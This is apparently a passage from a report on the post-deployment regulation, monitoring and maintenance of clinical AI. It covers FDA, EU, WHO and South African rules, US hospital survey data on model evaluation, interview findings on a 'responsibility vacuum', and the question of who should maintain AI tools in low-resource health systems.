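US rules now let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how the company will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and 16.7% of them reported such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The plans make updating easier but do not require it, and a hospital still has to check its own settings after an update.

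In draft guidance from 2025, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA also proposed that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". This draft recommendation is much weaker than the existing duty to report deaths and injuries.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by classing health-related AI as high-risk and requiring developers to document their training data, provide for human oversight and monitor their products after sale, according to PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The older medical device law, which requires field safety notices, is separate from the AI Act. A clinic outside Europe that buys a European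 product may benefit from the manufacturer's monitoring, but only if that monitoring covers patients and equipment like the clinic's.

In its 2023 guidance, the World Health Organization recommends evaluation throughout a product's life and clear accountability. The guidance can influence national rules, but WHO has no inspectors to enforce it in clinics.

South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, published its first guidance on AI medical devices in 2025. PATH describes its main demands on manufacturers:

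- a technical file that explains the algorithm, its validation and its protection against cyberattacks;
- evidence that the product is safe and useful for local patients, even if the training data came from abroad;
- surveillance after launch for drift and unsafe outputs;
- an advance plan for changes, if the algorithm adapts over time.

In principle, the requirements PATH lists cover much of what went wrong in the imaginary tuberculosis van, since a manufacturer that watched for drift might notice that its new version flagged far fewer people. But those requirements apply to manufacturers, and the programme chooses the threshold.

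Enforcement is harder to judge. PATH reports that rules for AI are limited or absent in many low- and middle-income countries, and that many health ministries and regulators lack the technical staff to assess a product's safety. They often leave such decisions to outside partners, who may have chosen or paid for the product. A regulator without that staff can ask for a monitoring report but may have nobody who would notice that it omits cases the product missed.

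### Imported and donated systems

US law requires both manufacturers and importers to report incidents, so someone is still responsible when a foreign manufacturer has no presence in the country. Babic and colleagues do not list donors among the groups with this duty, so a charity that gives software to a clinic would have to report incidents only if it also counted as a manufacturer, importer or user facility. Elsewhere, responsibility depends on national law, and a clinic that receives free software may have no contract that assigns it.

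PATH describes pilots in two countries where responsibility was unclear. In Nigeria, community health workers can call a hotline to ask a language model for advice. External partners managed the cloud systems that stored the conversations, which led to a debate about who controlled the data. If a health worker received dangerous advice, the Nigerian authorities would need the partners' records to find out what the advice was. In Rwanda, pilots of a voice-based assistant raised the question of who was accountable when its advice conflicted with the national rules for referring patients.

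A donor and a clinic could resolve most of this in a short agreement before installation. The agreement would specify who reports incidents, which authority receives the reports, and who may switch the system off, and it would give the clinic access to the stored records. Naming the person who reports incidents is especially important for a donated system, because the donor's staff may move to another project while the clinic is still using the software.

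### What US hospitals report checking

Each year, the American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their computer systems. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from the US government's health technology office (ASTP), reports that 71% used AI in their electronic records in 2024 to make predictions, such as which patients would deteriorate, up from 66% in 2023.

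In Health Affairs, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, most often to forecast the course of inpatients' illness (92% of those hospitals) or to identify high-risk outpatients (79%), according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data and only 44% had checked them for bias, MedTech Dive reports.

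Hospitals with more funds and technical expertise were more likely to have models and to evaluate them, while those that relied on outside developers were less likely to do so, according to the University of Minnesota. Nong warned that poorer hospitals buy ready-made products that may not suit their patients. Most hospitals used at least some ready-made models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that 79% got models from the supplier of their electronic records.

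The hospitals least able to check a model are also less likely to have one. Healthcare Dive reports that half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals. The figures were 56% for rural hospitals and 81% for urban ones. Some of the poorest hospitals therefore avoid the risks of neglected AI because they have none, but they also miss any benefit it might bring. More of them will be exposed to those risks as suppliers of electronic health records build more models into their standard products.

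Reported checks rose in 2024, but estimates of how much monitoring took place depend on how researchers count it. Two analyses of the same survey differ by up to 21 percentage points.

| Check, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | Healthcare Dive, from the government brief | *Adoption of Machine Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 74% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58.1% |

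The lower figures come from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which appears to count a hospital only if it evaluated most or all of its models. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked hospitals what proportion of their models they had evaluated, so the government probably also counted hospitals that had evaluated only a few. If that explains the gap, about a fifth of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated some of their models but not most of them.

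Even the stricter figure may overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. A respondent who reports monitoring does not have to state how often it happens, whether anyone compares predictions with outcomes, or what staff did when a model failed. Mayo Clinic's team, for example, could truthfully have reported monitoring its palliative care model, although it never checked whether the predictions were right.

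The answers also depend on who replies. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that in the 2025 round, the association wrote to chief executives and asked them to pass the form to the person who knew most about health IT. The response rate was 55%. Researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that replied less often, such as small or rural ones. Weighting cannot correct the results if, among similar hospitals, those with neglected systems were less willing to answer questions about them. The article also reports that generative AI is now more common in US hospitals than predictive AI. A hospital may therefore monitor its risk scores but have no equivalent check on its language models.

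### The responsibility vacuum

Interviews give a less tidy account of monitoring. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 specialists, including clinicians, computer scientists, lawyers and people who run hospital information systems. All but two worked in the United States.

Nearly all respondents knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe a specific failure. But hospitals had usually discovered these failures by chance, and the researchers found no well-funded, structured maintenance programme, even at large academic centres. One senior official recalled that his centre had monitored nothing five years earlier, then decided that someone should at least check each model once a year. Another hospital looked at a tool's overall accuracy "at some time point down the road".

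One interviewee had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher found that the data made no sense. The failure did not involve AI, but a model that used those results would have received wrong inputs throughout.

Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum. People from many professions help install a model, and each group can assume that another will maintain it. Doctors use the scores but do not see the model's overall error rate. Data scientists can measure the errors but may have moved to the next project. The supplier has the code but lacks data on patients' outcomes.

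The researchers also argue that some neglect is convenient for hospitals. Hospitals win attention and funding for adopting new tools, not for maintaining old ones, and several interviewees said they feared being left behind. A hospital that doesn't measure a model's errors may also find it easier to deny that it knew about a harm. The interviews support the first explanation better, because interviewees described the pressure to innovate from experience, whereas the idea that hospitals avoid learning about errors to escape liability is largely the researchers' interpretation, supported by earlier scholarship.

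The interviews help to explain the high survey figures. A hospital that looks at each model only once a year could report that it monitors all of them. The interviews don't measure how common neglect is, because the researchers found participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and people who worry about maintenance may have been more willing to talk.

One legal expert worried about moving a model from a large academic centre to a small community clinic in Idaho: "It's gonna break in the second place and we're not gonna notice." The academic centre at least has someone whose job includes thinking about such failures.

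### Staff and equipment in poorer countries

A survey by the Global Health Delivery Project at Harvard, included in PATH's report, gives some idea of the technology clinicians have to work with. More than 800 clinicians from 90 countries replied, 70% of them in Africa and Asia. Fewer than half had a computer at work, and only a quarter had a device set aside for clinical use. Over 90% used smartphones professionally. Fewer than 20% used electronic health records, and nearly half still relied on paper.

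These conditions rule out much of the monitoring that American hospitals describe. Software cannot compare a model's predictions with later diagnoses if the diagnoses are in a paper register. A clerk could still make the comparison by hand for a small sample, such as 50 patients. The clinic could also report faults by phone, since nearly everyone has one.

About 80% of respondents wanted to learn how to use AI in their work, but only a third felt confident doing so, and they named lack of training and institutional support among the barriers. They belonged to a network of clinicians who use medical evidence resources, so they were probably more enthusiastic about technology, and better connected, than their colleagues. The survey asked about using AI, which takes less expertise than maintenance tasks such as recalibrating a model.

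*The Deployable AI Index*, from the international health organisation Jhpiego, lists what a health system should have before it installs AI, including staff trained to maintain the AI as well as use it, a named person for each duty, and a way to escalate problems. The index multiplies scores for readiness, safety and affordability, then divides by a score for how difficult the AI is to introduce. Because the scores are multiplied, a strength in one area cannot fully make up for a severe weakness in another. If a hospital scores 0.9 each for readiness and safety but 0.1 for affordability, the product is only 0.08, whereas the average is 0.63. Jhpiego presents the index as a framework that still needs testing, so it is not evidence of how many hospitals meet its conditions.

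### Should suppliers or local staff do the upkeep?

Suppliers have strong advantages in maintaining AI systems. They employ the engineers, can see the model's code, can compare hundreds of sites and can spread the cost over all their customers. Where the licence forbids changes to the model, local staff could not repair a fault even if they found one.

But a supplier that does not know a place is a poor judge of what counts as good advice there. Intelehealth, an Indian telemedicine organisation, tested a language model on cases from a programme for rural and tribal patients. PATH reports that doctors using the model diagnosed more accurately, but doctors without it gave better recommendations on tests, medical advice and referrals, partly because some of the model's suggestions assumed services that rural India does not have. A supplier that tracked only diagnostic accuracy would have seen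 an improvement and missed the worse recommendations.

The University of Birmingham found similar gaps when it helped teams in six countries evaluate their tools on cases written by local clinicians. Most tools handled the core medicine well, but some maternal health tools missed local danger signs.

Suppliers also have an interest in favourable results, and they can go out of business, as Babylon did. Local staff are more likely to remain after a foreign company leaves. Many health workers and officials object to foreign organisations holding the data and making the decisions, and PATH argues that countries need their own experts to avoid that dependence.

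The case for local upkeep is weaker if each clinic has to maintain its own model. The American interviews suggest that even rich academic centres struggle to do this. A district hospital with no data analyst would fail, and an official policy of local responsibility would then give the supplier an excuse to do nothing. A country or a national disease programme could more realistically do the work, because it could employ a few specialists to serve hundreds of clinics.

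The work could then go to whoever has the information for it.

| Task | Who is best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test each new version and announce what changed | Supplier | It knows what it altered and has images from many sites |
| Choose thresholds and update guideline summaries | National programme, with clinics | The choice depends on local tests, drugs and rules |
| Look for missed cases in a random sample | National programme | One clinic sees too few cases |
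| Count flagged patients and report odd results | Clinic | Staff see changes first |
| Order a faulty product out of use | Regulator | The supplier would lose money by doing so |

Each arrangement fails if the parties do not exchange information. For example, nobody may read a clinic's weekly counts, or a supplier's warning about a new version may go to the email address of someone who has left. In their review of clinical AI after development, El Arab and colleagues found that organisations could act on monitoring more easily when they had linked it to a procedure for correcting faults.

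Someone also has to pay for maintenance after the first grant ends. Jhpiego gives the example of a district hospital that wants to use AI to screen for tuberculosis and has three years of donor funding. The software could easily still be in use in the fourth year, so the hospital needs to decide before installation whether the health ministry will pay for upkeep or the hospital will switch the software off.
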